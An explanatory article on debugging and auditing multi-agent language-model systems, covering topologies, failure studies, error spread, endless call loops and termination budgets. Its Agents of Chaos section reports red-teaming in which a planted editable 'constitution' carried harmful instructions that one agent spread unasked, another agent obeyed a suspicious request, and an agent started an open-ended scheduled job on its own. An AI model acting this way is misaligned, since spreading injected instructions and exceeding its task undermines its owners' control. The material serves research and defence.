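# Debugging and auditing systems of language-model agents that call one another freely

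## What are systems in which agents call one another freely, and why are they hard to inspect?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory of its conversation and tools such as a web search or a command line. On each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and produces text. If the text contains a request for a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model takes another turn. Otherwise, the text is the agent's answer. A multi-agent system uses several agents for one task. An agent makes a call when it passes work or a message to another agent, which then runs.

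Developers divide work among agents for practical reasons. Independent tasks can run at the same time, and each agent's conversation stays free of unrelated material, two benefits listed in OpenAI's developer documentation. Many developers fix in advance which agent calls which, because unstructured collaboration often fails (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DIG to Heal*). Others let the agents decide while the system runs, so nobody can tell from the program beforehand which agents will communicate. When such a run goes wrong, somebody has to work out which agents took part, what they sent one another, and where the mistake was introduced.

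### Four agents and who may call whom

For example, four agents might produce a report. A planner divides up the work, a researcher collects facts, a writer drafts the text, and a checker compares the draft with the facts.

The simplest arrangement is a pipeline, in which the planner passes work to the researcher, the researcher to the writer, and the writer to the checker, always in that order. In an orchestrator arrangement, which engineers also call a star, the planner assigns work to the other three agents and collects their results, and those three never call each other. A tree adds layers. For example, the researcher might have its own assistants, one per topic, that report only to the researcher. An arbitrary graph can have any links, and at the extreme every agent may call every other.

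*Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents all of these as a directed graph G = (A, E), where A is the set of agents and E, a subset of A × A, is the set of links. A link from writer to checker means that the checker receives the writer's output. With only four agents, there are 12 possible one-way links, each present or absent, so a designer has 2¹² = 4,096 graphs to choose from. The graph the designer chooses is called the permitted graph.

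A topology is dynamic when the agents choose whom to call during the run. The fullest form is a free topology, in which any agent may call any other at any time and may start new agents. An inspector can then no longer rely on several features of a pipeline. Calls can form cycles, so the number of steps has no limit. New agents can appear, so no list of participants exists before the run. Several agents can be active at once, so the events no longer have one obvious order.

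### How a cycle turns into a chain

Suppose the writer and the checker may call each other. The permitted graph has two nodes and a cycle. In one run, the writer drafts a page and calls the checker. The checker finds a wrong date and calls the writer. The writer corrects the date, also rewords a sentence, and calls the checker again.

The record of calls that took place in one run is the execution graph, and it looks quite different. Every turn is a node of its own:

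writer, turn 1 → checker, turn 1 → writer, turn 2 → checker, turn 2 → …

The execution graph has no arrows back to earlier nodes, because a call cannot cause an earlier one. The two-node cycle in the permitted graph becomes a chain that grows by two nodes per round. The permitted graph doesn't determine how long that chain gets, so the same two nodes can produce an execution graph of four nodes or four thousand. A loop therefore appears in the execution graph as a long chain of repeated calls, and searching for a cycle there will not find it.

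The execution graph in *DIG to Heal* has nodes for activations and events. An activation is one agent's turn from start to end. An event is something such as a message, recorded with the times at which an agent generated it and others received it. Arrows run from an activation to the events it generated, and from an event to the activations it triggered. An agent that receives an event can act on it, leave it waiting, forward it or discard it, and Yang and colleagues label the arrow with the agent's response. If the checker dropped the researcher's warning, the full graph could record that, unlike a list of completed tasks. The agents act concurrently and have no fixed roles, set flow of control or limits on communication, so this work concerns freely connected systems. However, the formal model fixes the set of agents at the start, so it doesn't cover the creation of new ones.

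### Counting the routes

A rough measure of how much harder a free topology is to inspect is the number of routes that ten successive messages can take through the four agents, starting from the planner.

In a pipeline of four agents, each agent has one possible recipient, so ten messages can follow only 1 route. (The pipeline ends after three handovers, so to reach ten messages the checker has to hand back to the planner for another round, which adds no routes.) With the planner as orchestrator, the planner can send each of its messages to any of three workers, and each worker must reply to the planner. The planner sends five of the ten messages, so there are 3⁵ = 243 routes. When any agent may call any other, all ten messages have three possible recipients, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes.

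There are many more possible routes when agents can create new agents. If every sender can also start a new agent and pass the work to it, and the new agent can do whatever the others can, then each new agent adds one option for later senders. The same ten messages can then take 16,360,786 routes.

These figures count the possible routes without weighting them by likelihood. A writer agent has little reason to call the checker before it has written anything, and real agents probably use only a small share of the routes. But a tester who watches a hundred runs sees at most a hundred routes. At a minute per route, a developer could read all 243 orchestrator routes in about four hours but would need 41 days without sleep to read the 59,049.

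A route lists only the agents' names, not the text of their messages. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs can follow the same route with different text in every message. A changed phrase from the researcher may also lead the writer to call the checker instead of going back to the planner.

Timing multiplies the possibilities again. If the planner calls the other three at once, their replies can arrive in six different orders. If two chains of five messages each run side by side, the ten messages can interleave in 252 ways. Whether the order matters depends on what the agents do with what they receive. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, cites CALM, a theorem from distributed computing, which says that the programs that can reach a consistent result without coordination are exactly those that only add information and never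 retract it. He reads it as a reason why agents that only append to a shared notebook can work without locks, while agents that edit each other's entries would need them. Even with an append-only notebook, a writer that opens it before the researcher has finished may draft a different page, even if the notebook ends up the same. Meiklejohn adds that nobody has yet rigorously applied these tools from distributed computing to language-model agents.

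### From actors to self-chosen graphs

Programs whose parts call one another freely predate language models. In the actor model of concurrent computing, which Gul Agha set out in a 1986 book, a program consists of actors that exchange messages. An actor that receives a message may send messages to other actors, create new actors, and decide how to handle the next message. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang and colleagues count the actor model among the predecessors of their own formalism, but say such formalisms were not designed to preserve, in real time, the unpredictable natural-language exchanges of agents without a fixed protocol. Another difference is that a programmer can read an actor's code to learn how it will respond to a message, whereas a language model has no comparable code to read.

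Systems of several language models spread in 2023. Meiklejohn describes two methods in which the models debate. In one, by Du and colleagues, typically three copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds. In the other, by Liang and colleagues, two debaters are instructed to disagree and argue before a judge. In both, the designer decided in advance which models read which. Other researchers built general frameworks, such as AutoGen, which Wu and colleagues released in 2023. It let developers place several agents in a group chat, where a manager picks the next speaker. In a 2025 position paper, Yang and colleagues match an early system to each arrangement, with MetaGPT as the chain, CAMEL as the star, AutoGen as the tree and GPTSwarm as the fully connected graph. These labels are approximate, since a framework like AutoGen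 can support more than one arrangement. Meiklejohn complains that the early papers called everything "multi-agent collaboration" and treated the coordination structures as interchangeable.

Researchers then began to choose the graph to suit the task. The position paper defines the goal as finding, for each query x, the graph G that maximises a utility U(G; x), such as accuracy minus a penalty for the number of messages. In *AMAS*, Leong, Li and colleagues (2025) built a selector, a lightly adapted language model, that picks a communication graph for each input. Such a system is still fairly easy to inspect, because an inspector can store the chosen graph and compare it with what the agents then did. When the agents instead choose one call at a time, the inspector has only the record of the run.

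### What products allowed in late 2026

Agents that start other agents are now used outside the laboratory. Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely supported subagents, the usual name for agents that another agent starts. The makers' documentation gives the default limits. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives them for its coding tool, Claude Code, and *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* gives them for an experimental feature in which agents work as a team. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives the limits for its coding tool, Codex, as of June 2026, and OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* gives them for an open-source assistant.

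| Product | Layers of agents below the main one | Agents active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, beta (OpenAI) | no fixed limit | 3 by default, no fixed maximum |
| Claude Code subagents (Anthropic) | 3 by default | 20 by default |
| Claude Code agent teams (Anthropic) | teammates cannot start teammates | no hard limit on teammates |
| Codex, June 2026 (OpenAI) | 1 by default | 6 open threads by default |
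| OpenClaw (OpenClaw) | 5 by default | 5 children per agent by default |

A cap on how many agents are active at once does not limit how many a run can create in total. Neither the Responses API nor Claude Code limits the total number of subagents. Even modest-looking defaults can allow many. Under the two OpenClaw numbers alone, a full tree with five subagents per agent across five levels would hold 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents, although other limits also apply.

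Most of these products build trees, in which a parent agent starts child agents and collects their results. Two come closer to letting agents call one another freely. In the Responses API, both the main agent and its subagents can create an agent, message an existing one, give it more work, interrupt it, wait, and list the current agents. OpenAI advises developers to prefer a single agent if they need "a fixed, deterministic execution graph". In Claude Code's agent teams, any teammate can message any other by name, but only the lead can add teammates. The feature is off by default, but once a user turns it on, a team can form without anyone requesting one, because any subagent that the main agent names starts as a teammate.

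### What is left to look at after a run

In practice, the records of what agents did are kept in different places, though a developer could in principle record everything. OpenAI's Agents API, a separate service in which six subagents can run at once by default, sends the developer a stream of events as agents create and message each other. According to OpenAI, the stream is not a full transcript, its events can omit the content of messages, and a completed "create" action does not mean that the new agent finished its task. The developer has to fetch each subagent's history from saved records. To find out which agent ran a particular command, the developer looks up the turn the command belongs to.

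Agents can also influence one another without sending a message. In the same service, the agents share one file system whenever they have files to work with. If the researcher saves a table with a wrong figure and the writer opens it an hour later, the writer gets the wrong figure without any call between the two agents.

Compression also makes these systems hard to inspect. A Claude Code subagent works in its own conversation and returns a summary to the agent that started it. With three layers, the result of a mistake at the bottom is summarized at every layer before it reaches the main conversation, and any of those summaries may leave out the detail that would have revealed the mistake.

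The final output reveals little about how the agents produced it. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang and colleagues say that stalled agents, lost subproblems, duplicated work and premature termination are hard to locate from the final output alone. Suppose the four agents deliver a report with no section on costs. The report would look the same whether the planner never asked for the section, nobody read the researcher's notes on costs, the writer discarded those notes, or the checker approved the report while the writer was still working.

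### Debugging and auditing

Two sorts of people want to get behind that gap, and they need different things.

A system's own developers debug it to find the cause of a fault and repair it. They can read every agent's instructions, change a line and run the system again. They only need enough evidence to convince themselves. If a developer suspects that the checker's instructions never mention completeness, adds a sentence, and finds that the missing section appears in all twenty new runs, the debugging may be finished, even if nobody learns exactly what happened in the original run.

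An audit has to establish what happened in that original run and who was responsible for it, in a form that someone outside the team can check. The auditor may work for a regulator, a customer or an insurer, and often cannot rerun anything. Even twenty good runs after a repair would not show who let the bad report go out. The auditor needs a trace, the stored record of the run with its messages, model inputs and outputs, and tool use, and some reason to believe that the trace is complete and that the developers did not edit it afterwards. The auditor also has to find out who deployed the checker, who gave it authority to approve a report, and who could have stopped the run.

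## In what ways do groups of agents fail that single agents do not?

Some failures need at least two agents. A task can go undone because each agent leaves it to another, agents can get stuck waiting for each other, and one agent can base its reasoning on another's mistake. Agents in groups also fail in the ways a single agent can, such as misreading a table, repeating a step or stopping halfway through a job.

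### Stalled, busy, duplicated and lost

The planner, researcher, writer and checker can fail in four such ways without any of them making an obvious mistake.

In a deadlock, work remains but every agent is waiting. Suppose the writer sends an outline to the checker and waits for approval before drafting. The checker has instructions to judge only complete drafts, so it waits for one. The researcher has finished, and the planner is waiting for the report. No agent will act again unless something outside the group wakes one. Each agent followed its instructions. A spending alarm won't go off either, because a stalled run costs almost nothing.

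In a livelock, the agents keep acting but the task makes no progress. For example, a checker agent asks for a shorter introduction, and a writer agent cuts the background. The checker then asks for the background, and the writer puts it back. Each message is reasonable on its own. If nothing limits the number of calls, the livelock is also an endless call loop.

Agents can duplicate work, as when the planner asks the researcher for cost figures and the writer, which never saw that request, starts a new agent to find the same figures. This wastes money, but the bigger problem may be that the report can end up with two different totals. Work can also get lost, as when the researcher sends the figures to the checker, which discards them because it has no draft to compare them with. The report then has no cost figures, even though the planner's list shows the task as assigned and the researcher's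 shows it as done.

How a system assigns turns affects whether its agents can deadlock or livelock. If a manager always picks a next speaker, strict deadlock is impossible because some agent always gets a turn. Livelock is still possible, for example when four agents each use their turn to report that they are waiting.

### What 1,642 traces contain

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) labels the failures in 1,642 traces from seven open-source multi-agent frameworks. Its taxonomy of 14 failure modes, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), was drawn from the traces rather than from a prior theory. Six experts examined 150 traces from five of the frameworks, averaging over 15,000 lines each. They noted each kind of failure they saw, then compared and merged their notes until further traces yielded nothing new.

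In each of three rounds, three annotators then labelled five traces independently, resolved their disagreements and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators averaged 0.88 in the final rounds, which is high, but it was measured on few traces and between people who had just settled the definitions together.

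The researchers had OpenAI's o1 label the full set, using the definitions and some worked examples. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures that the experts had marked, which is more informative than its 94% accuracy. Most failure modes are absent from any given trace, so a judge that flagged nothing would also be right most of the time.

| Category | Failure modes and their share of all labelled failures |
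|---|---|
| System design, 44% | repeating a step 15.7%; not recognising completion 12.4%; disobeying the task 11.8%; losing the conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Between agents, 32% | acting against one's own reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
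| Checking, 24% | checking wrongly 9.1%; checking partly or not at all 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels, not of runs. Repeated steps account for 15.7% of the labels, which doesn't mean that about one run in six repeats a step.

Most of the common failure modes could also occur in an agent working alone. Only two, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information from another agent, strictly require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the labels. That figure probably understates the group's role, because the labels describe symptoms, not causes. For example, an agent may repeat a step because another agent sent it a confusing message. All seven frameworks are multi-agent, so the data can't show how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

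Agents rarely withhold information from one another, but Cemri and colleagues found this behavior almost exclusively in failed runs. In one trace, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to a service. The phone agent had access to the rules for the username format but never passed them on. The supervisor never asked for them, and the logins kept failing until the task failed.

The overall failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but they were measured on different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They are also out of date, since the models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others released between 2023 and early 2025. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to traces from three newer models. Step repetition was again the most common failure for all three, with 36 instances for Gemini-3-Flash and 86 for GPT-OSS-120B. Wrong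 checks distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than step repetition did, appearing in 66% of Gemini-3-Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones. The newer figures come from the controller of one system, so they don't update the failure rates for groups in general.

MAST's failure shares have two limitations that matter more than the age of the models. First, the systems in MAST are mostly assembly lines, hierarchies and stars, and MAST has no label for deadlock, so the shares are a poor guide to systems whose agents call one another freely. Second, benchmark runs mostly expose failures that end in a wrong answer or an unfinished task. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of an agent system in daily operation, covers incidents that caused no visible task failure, set off no alarm, and were discovered hours to months later.

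### How a small error spreads

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, Gradient Institute, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from a factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units. A planning agent then receives both the inflated forecast and the confirmation that materials are on the way, and rearranges the whole factory. After the first misreading, every agent responds sensibly to the information it receives. The error is hard to spot because it reaches the planning agent twice, the second time looking like independent support.

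In an experiment described as a case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any real evidence.

Small errors can compound quickly over many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all the steps in a 20-step task succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 40 steps, the probability is about 13%. When agents call one another freely, nobody knows the number of steps in advance, so even this simple estimate can't be calculated beforehand.

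Both assumptions fail in practice, with opposite effects on the success rate. Agents do correct one another. If a checker caught and repaired half of the errors at every step, each step would be 97.5% reliable and the whole run would succeed about 60% of the time. But a checker can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which lowers that figure.

Errors aren't independent either, because the same difficult input can cause many steps to fail. In the extreme case, every step fails on one task in twenty and no step fails on the rest. Each step is still 95% reliable, but 95% of runs now succeed. The actual success rate can therefore be higher or lower than 36%, and a respectable score for each agent is weak evidence of how well the group will perform.

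Correlated errors make it more likely that every step in a chain succeeds, but they make checks less effective. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1%. If they miss the same errors, the second checker will approve every error the first one missed. Agents built on the same or a similar model share blind spots and can fail together without exchanging messages, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems to, since their training data and methods overlap.

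They distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents talk one another into an error. One agent makes a claim, others agree, and each agreement puts more pressure on the remaining agents, although perhaps no agent would have been confident alone. The case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* also include an example in which one agent abandoned a correct minority view after its peers criticized it.

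How much of an error gets through a group depends on whether each agent rejects, revises or adopts the wrong messages it receives. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same question with and without a planted error, and used a model to score how far each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. From many such pairs, they fitted a matrix M for each agent, so that the difference in its output is roughly M times the difference in its input. They then predicted the effect on the final answer by multiplying the matrices along each chain of calls and adding the results.

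The four-agent example, with a single number in place of the matrix, shows why extra connections can hurt. Suppose the researcher's notes contain an error, and the writer and the checker each pass on 60% of any error they receive. If the notes reach the checker only through the writer, the checker passes on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the original error. If the checker also reads the notes directly, and the two inputs simply add, it passes on 0.6 × (0.6 + 1) = 96%. The direct route adds to the error because it carries the same mistake as the route through the writer, even though it looks like a safeguard.

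Yu and colleagues tested a method for predicting how strongly errors spread among agents, using six arrangements of agents, including a mesh. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a regression that ignored the individual agents. However, the method needs the calls between agents as input, so if agents choose their own calls, a developer could apply it only after the run.

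### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

The closest evidence on systems whose agents call one another freely comes from *Agents of Chaos*, in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw to set up six agents, each on its own virtual machine with email, stored files and a command line. The agents could message people and one another on Discord, and could rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study gives no failure rates because it aimed to show that particular failures can happen, for which one example is enough.

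The longest exchange began when someone other than the owner told two agents, Ash and Flux, to act as relays, each answering the other's posts with its thoughts and a new question. They were still going at least nine days later. Without being asked, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text). That is not much for nine days, so the open-ended job on the owner's server seems more worrying than the bill.

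The researchers had the idea after a false alarm. Two agents had been answering each other, and the owner panicked and shut one down, only to learn later that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even people watching the chat live couldn't tell an endless loop from an ordinary conversation.

Another attempt to start a loop produced a failure with no single-agent counterpart. Flux mistook its own earlier posts in the shared channel for messages from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. Ash described the confusion correctly in its posts but didn't intervene. Flux recognized its mistake after about six minutes.

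Agents can reinforce each other's errors even when they reach the correct answer. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor would also have said yes. They then compared notes, and one praised the other's agreement as "good redundancy". An auditor who looked only at the outcome would have counted two independent checks, although both agents had relied on the same flawed method.

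Agents also passed on dangerous material. One researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution", stored in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash shared the link with another agent without being asked. Sharing information sometimes helped, though. Doug refused a suspicious request to move a file, but Mira complied with it. Doug posted a warning after reading Mira's summary of the day, and Mira replied that it would refuse such requests in future.

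Shapira and colleagues report that people started most of the agents' actions and that scheduled jobs often failed to run. The study therefore shows what agents with open channels can be led to do, but provides much less evidence about what they would do if left alone.

### Are the connections to blame?

A sceptic could accept all of these cases and still attribute the failures to the individual agents. The livelock between the writer and the checker would then come from a badly written prompt, and the repeated steps from a weak model. Better prompts and models would fix both without any change to how the agents are connected.

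Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs to ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. In some traces, the chief product officer had closed a discussion before the chief executive agreed. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the agents that verify the work to look at edge cases. With the same model, success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. In a separate repair, they changed the connections between agents so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, up to a maximum number of rounds, and success reached 40.6%.

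These gains are small. The scores represent 8, 11 and 13 tasks out of 32, and three extra tasks could easily be luck. On HumanEval, a larger set of programming problems, the scores were 89.6%, 90.3% and 91.5%. In a maths system running on GPT-4, a better prompt added five points, while a new arrangement of agents produced no significant gain. The ChatDev repair is evidence against blaming the model alone. But its 9.4-point gain came from editing prompts, as the sceptic recommends, even if the edit mostly concerned which agent may overrule which.

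The difference is larger between two whole frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, which passes work along an assembly line. When both used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 100 programming tasks, agents failed to recognise completion in 94 ChatDev runs and 3 MetaGPT runs. Design evidently matters a great deal, but the model matters too, since MetaGPT's count rose from 3 to 76 with the weaker CodeLlama. The two frameworks differ in their prompts as much as in how their agents are connected, so the comparison can't show which part of the design made the difference.

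Two newer studies, both summarised in Meiklejohn's *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), suggest that neither changing how agents are connected nor using a stronger model is a general fix. In Silo-Bench, a set of 1,620 experiments, agents formed sensible patterns of communication and exchanged the right information, but failed to combine it into a correct answer. In MAS-FIRE, researchers planted faults in working systems, including an instruction to trust another agent unconditionally. Under that fault, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, although GPT-5 is the stronger model on most benchmarks. Meiklejohn's explanation is that a model that follows instructions more strictly also follows bad ones from other agents.

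## How do endless call loops arise, and what guarantees that a system stops?

An agent takes another turn whenever its model calls a tool or another agent. It stops only when the model produces output that the code accepts as a final answer, and nothing guarantees that it will. Calls can therefore loop endlessly unless a bound, meaning a limit that ordinary code enforces, covers the whole path from one turn to the next.

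*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a potentially endless loop in an open-source project called Bisheng. A function sends a conversation to a language model and checks why the model ended its reply. If the model requests a web search, the function adds two messages to the conversation and sends it back. It repeats this until the model ends a reply for some other reason. The code contains a break statement, but it only exits an inner loop over the tools requested in one reply. A model will usually stop requesting searches after a few rounds, but the function does not count the rounds or track the time.

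Each pass of such a loop sends more tokens than the last, because it sends the whole conversation again. Suppose each pass adds 1,000 tokens. Ten passes then send 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000 tokens in total, and a hundred passes send about 5 million, over 90 times as many. Eventually the conversation may become too long for the model to read, and the request fails, which ends some loops by accident. In other systems, the code shortens the conversation or catches the error, and the loop continues.

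A loop that runs through several agents is harder to see in the code. The writer's code receives a message, runs the model and may call the checker. The checker's code does the same and may call the writer. A developer who reads only one of the two won't see the loop.

### Searching code for missing bounds

The execution graph of a run has no cycles, so a search for loops has to start from what the code permits. Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan for this search and named it after their term "infinite agentic loops". It reads a project's source code without running it and handles Python projects written with any of eight agent frameworks.

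IAL-Scan first translates each project into a common form. A handover between agents might be a function call in one framework and a line of configuration in another, but both become the same kind of record. Records cover whatever decides whether to continue, model requests and tool use, data that grows with each pass, and exits and bounds.

It then builds a graph whose nodes are mainly decisions, costly actions and growing data, and whose arrows show what can lead to what. The arrows include links that are not written in the developer's own code, such as the one a group-chat manager creates when it passes the turn from one agent to another.

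In this graph, the tool looks for strongly connected components, which are sets of nodes where one can follow the arrows from any node to any other. The writer and the checker form one if each can call the other. A publisher that receives the finished text and calls no other agent is outside it. Every cycle lies inside such a component, so finding the components finds every place where the graph can repeat. IAL-Scan ignores exits and bounds at this stage.

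The last step is to check whether a bound covers each cycle. IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether the cycle repeats, such as a model's output, a tool's result or an error, and looks for a limit on it. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound, and neither does a limit that covers only part of the cycle. For example, an agent may have a cap on its turns, but if an evaluator reruns the agent until the result is good enough, each rerun resets the turn count and nothing limits the number of reruns.

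Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 repositories of agent applications. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, which was allowed only to discard candidates, then reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers read each remaining candidate's code and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six had bounds that IAL-Scan had failed to recognize, such as a counter outside the loop.

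| Pattern | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying after an error, without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool use, without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between several agents, without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated running, delegation or evaluation of agents | 5 | 4 |

Only the 14 chats are clearly loops between agents, although some of the other patterns can involve several agents. Many of the remaining loops need only one model and careless error handling. In a project called LiteRAG, the code discards parsing errors and keeps asking a model for a plan until it can parse the answer, so it never stops if every plan is malformed. An assistant published by NVIDIA handles an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and trying again, with no limit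 on the attempts.

A confirmed loop here is one that the reviewers found in the code, whether or not anyone saw it run endlessly. It may still be a security problem. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can't change the code but can send the agent ordinary inputs, such as a document that makes a tool fail every time. They judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up costs or tie up the model service.

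Nobody knows how many loops IAL-Scan missed. The researchers compared it with two simpler methods: a coding agent that inspected each project and a model that read the files one by one. Reviewers found seven real loops among the places that only those methods flagged. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so it didn't measure what IAL-Scan missed in the other 6,285. The filter is also unstable, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops in three runs on the same candidates. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, and the true share could be much higher.

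Still, a developer probably can't get the same result by asking a coding agent to look for loops. The agent in the comparison found 50 of the 68, raised 140 alerts, and used about 34 times as many tokens per project. It had only three minutes per project and hit a time limit or an error in 75 projects, so it might have done better with more time.

IAL-Scan can find only loops that are visible in source code, so it misses agents that have every formal means of stopping but make no progress. Searching for cycles is also trivial when any agent may call any other, because all the agents then belong to one strongly connected component and the system can clearly loop. The only useful check left is whether a bound covers the whole system.

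### Why a cap on each agent is not enough

Capping each agent's turns doesn't guarantee that a system stops if agents can start new agents. Suppose every agent may take at most ten turns, and each turn may start a new agent with ten turns of its own. The first agent can start 10 agents, those can start 100, and those can start 1,000. The total can grow without limit even though no agent exceeds its cap. Lowering the cap to one turn wouldn't help, because each agent could use its turn to start another.

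A cap on each agent's turns guarantees that the system stops if the set of agents is fixed and the count runs for the whole run. Four agents with ten turns each, for example, can take at most 40 turns in total. If the count restarts with every call, the writer and the checker can call each other forever without either getting past its second turn in any one call.

A developer can add a limit on depth. The first agent has depth 0, the agents it calls have depth 1, and so on, and the code refuses any call beyond the maximum. With a maximum depth of 5 and at most 3 calls per agent, the number of agent runs is at most

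1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

If each agent can make at most b calls and calls can nest to depth d, the limit is (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) agent runs, for b greater than 1. With three calls per agent and a depth of 5, that is 364 runs. One more layer raises the limit to 1,093, and allowing ten calls per agent at depth 5 raises it to 111,111. If each of the 364 runs can take ten turns, the models can take 3,640 turns in all.

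The limit of three calls must apply to the total number an agent run makes. A limit of three active calls at once is much weaker, because an agent can start three, wait for them to finish, and start three more.

Depth also has to be recorded for each message rather than each agent. If it is recorded for each agent, the writer and the checker can both stay at depth 1 while they send messages back and forth indefinitely. It is safer to give each message a depth one greater than that of the message that caused it. Internet packets carry a similar counter, which each router lowers by one. A router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero, so a routing error cannot keep a packet circling forever.

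### A shared budget

A shared budget gives a simpler guarantee. The developer sets a whole number of units, B, for the entire run and keeps the count in ordinary code that the agents can't change. Every call has to go through that code. If enough units remain, the code subtracts the number the call requires, which is at least one, and starts the call. Otherwise, it refuses the call.

At most B calls can then start, because the count begins at B, never rises, and drops by at least one with each call, and the code never lets it fall below zero. There is therefore a last call. After it starts, the only activity left is in the calls already in progress, and there are at most B of those. If each of them returns, the run is over, because no call is in progress and no agent can start another.

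The proof doesn't depend on which agents call which, in what order, or how many agents there are. Unlike most other results about these systems, it therefore holds even when agents call one another freely, run concurrently, and are created during the run.

The guarantee depends on how the budget works. Each call must subtract at least a fixed minimum, because otherwise an endless series of calls could subtract a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on without ever using up one unit. In practice, the danger is a budget that counts only money, because some calls are free, such as requests to a model on the developer's own computer. The system must also check the budget and subtract from it in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, the planner and the researcher could both see that one unit remains before either subtracts it, and both calls would start.

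A budget guarantees termination only if every call returns. A tool may wait forever for a website to respond. A deadlock uses none of the budget, so the budget never runs out. A complete guarantee also needs time limits on each call and on the whole run.

The budget also has to cover everything that can repeat. If it counts only calls between agents, one agent can loop by itself without using any of the budget, so the code should count model requests and tool use too. A budget for one run also doesn't limit work that starts outside that run. If every scheduled job gets a new budget, an exchange like the nine-day one between Ash and Flux can continue although no single run exceeds its limit. An agent with a command line and a password for a model service could start a program that bypasses the counter.

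Developers can also divide the budget instead of sharing one pool. With 100 units, the planner might keep 10 and give 30 to each of the other three agents, each of which would supply any new agents from its own 30. The total is still at most 100, and no central counter has to approve every call. But the researcher can run out while the checker has 25 units that it will never use. With a shared pool, a researcher stuck in a loop can use all the remaining units before the checker starts.

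### Could someone check in advance that a system stops?

Developers can prove beforehand that some systems stop by themselves, and those systems don't need a bound. For example, a pipeline in which four agents take one turn each will stop, provided that the model requests return. But no procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether it will stop.

The underlying result, which Alan Turing published in 1936, is that no procedure can correctly determine for every computer program whether it stops. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs forever. The procedure would give the wrong answer for that program.

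The halting problem applies to agent systems because an agent with a command line can run any program. For any program, a developer can build a system whose single agent starts that program and finishes when the program does. A procedure that could decide whether each agent system stops could therefore decide the same for every program, which is impossible.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could examine every state that a system can reach, but in practice there are far too many. Even a conversation of exactly 100,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^500,000 different forms.

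Testing can't guarantee that a system stops either, because models usually generate text partly at random and a small change in their behavior can have a large effect. Suppose that each agent run either finishes without calling anyone or starts two more runs, independently of all the others. If it starts two with 45% probability, the system is certain to stop, after ten runs on average. At 55%, the system has about an 18% chance of never stopping. Real agents don't behave independently, so these numbers are only an illustration. But a reworded prompt or a new model could plausibly cause a shift of that size, and tests run before the change wouldn't detect it.

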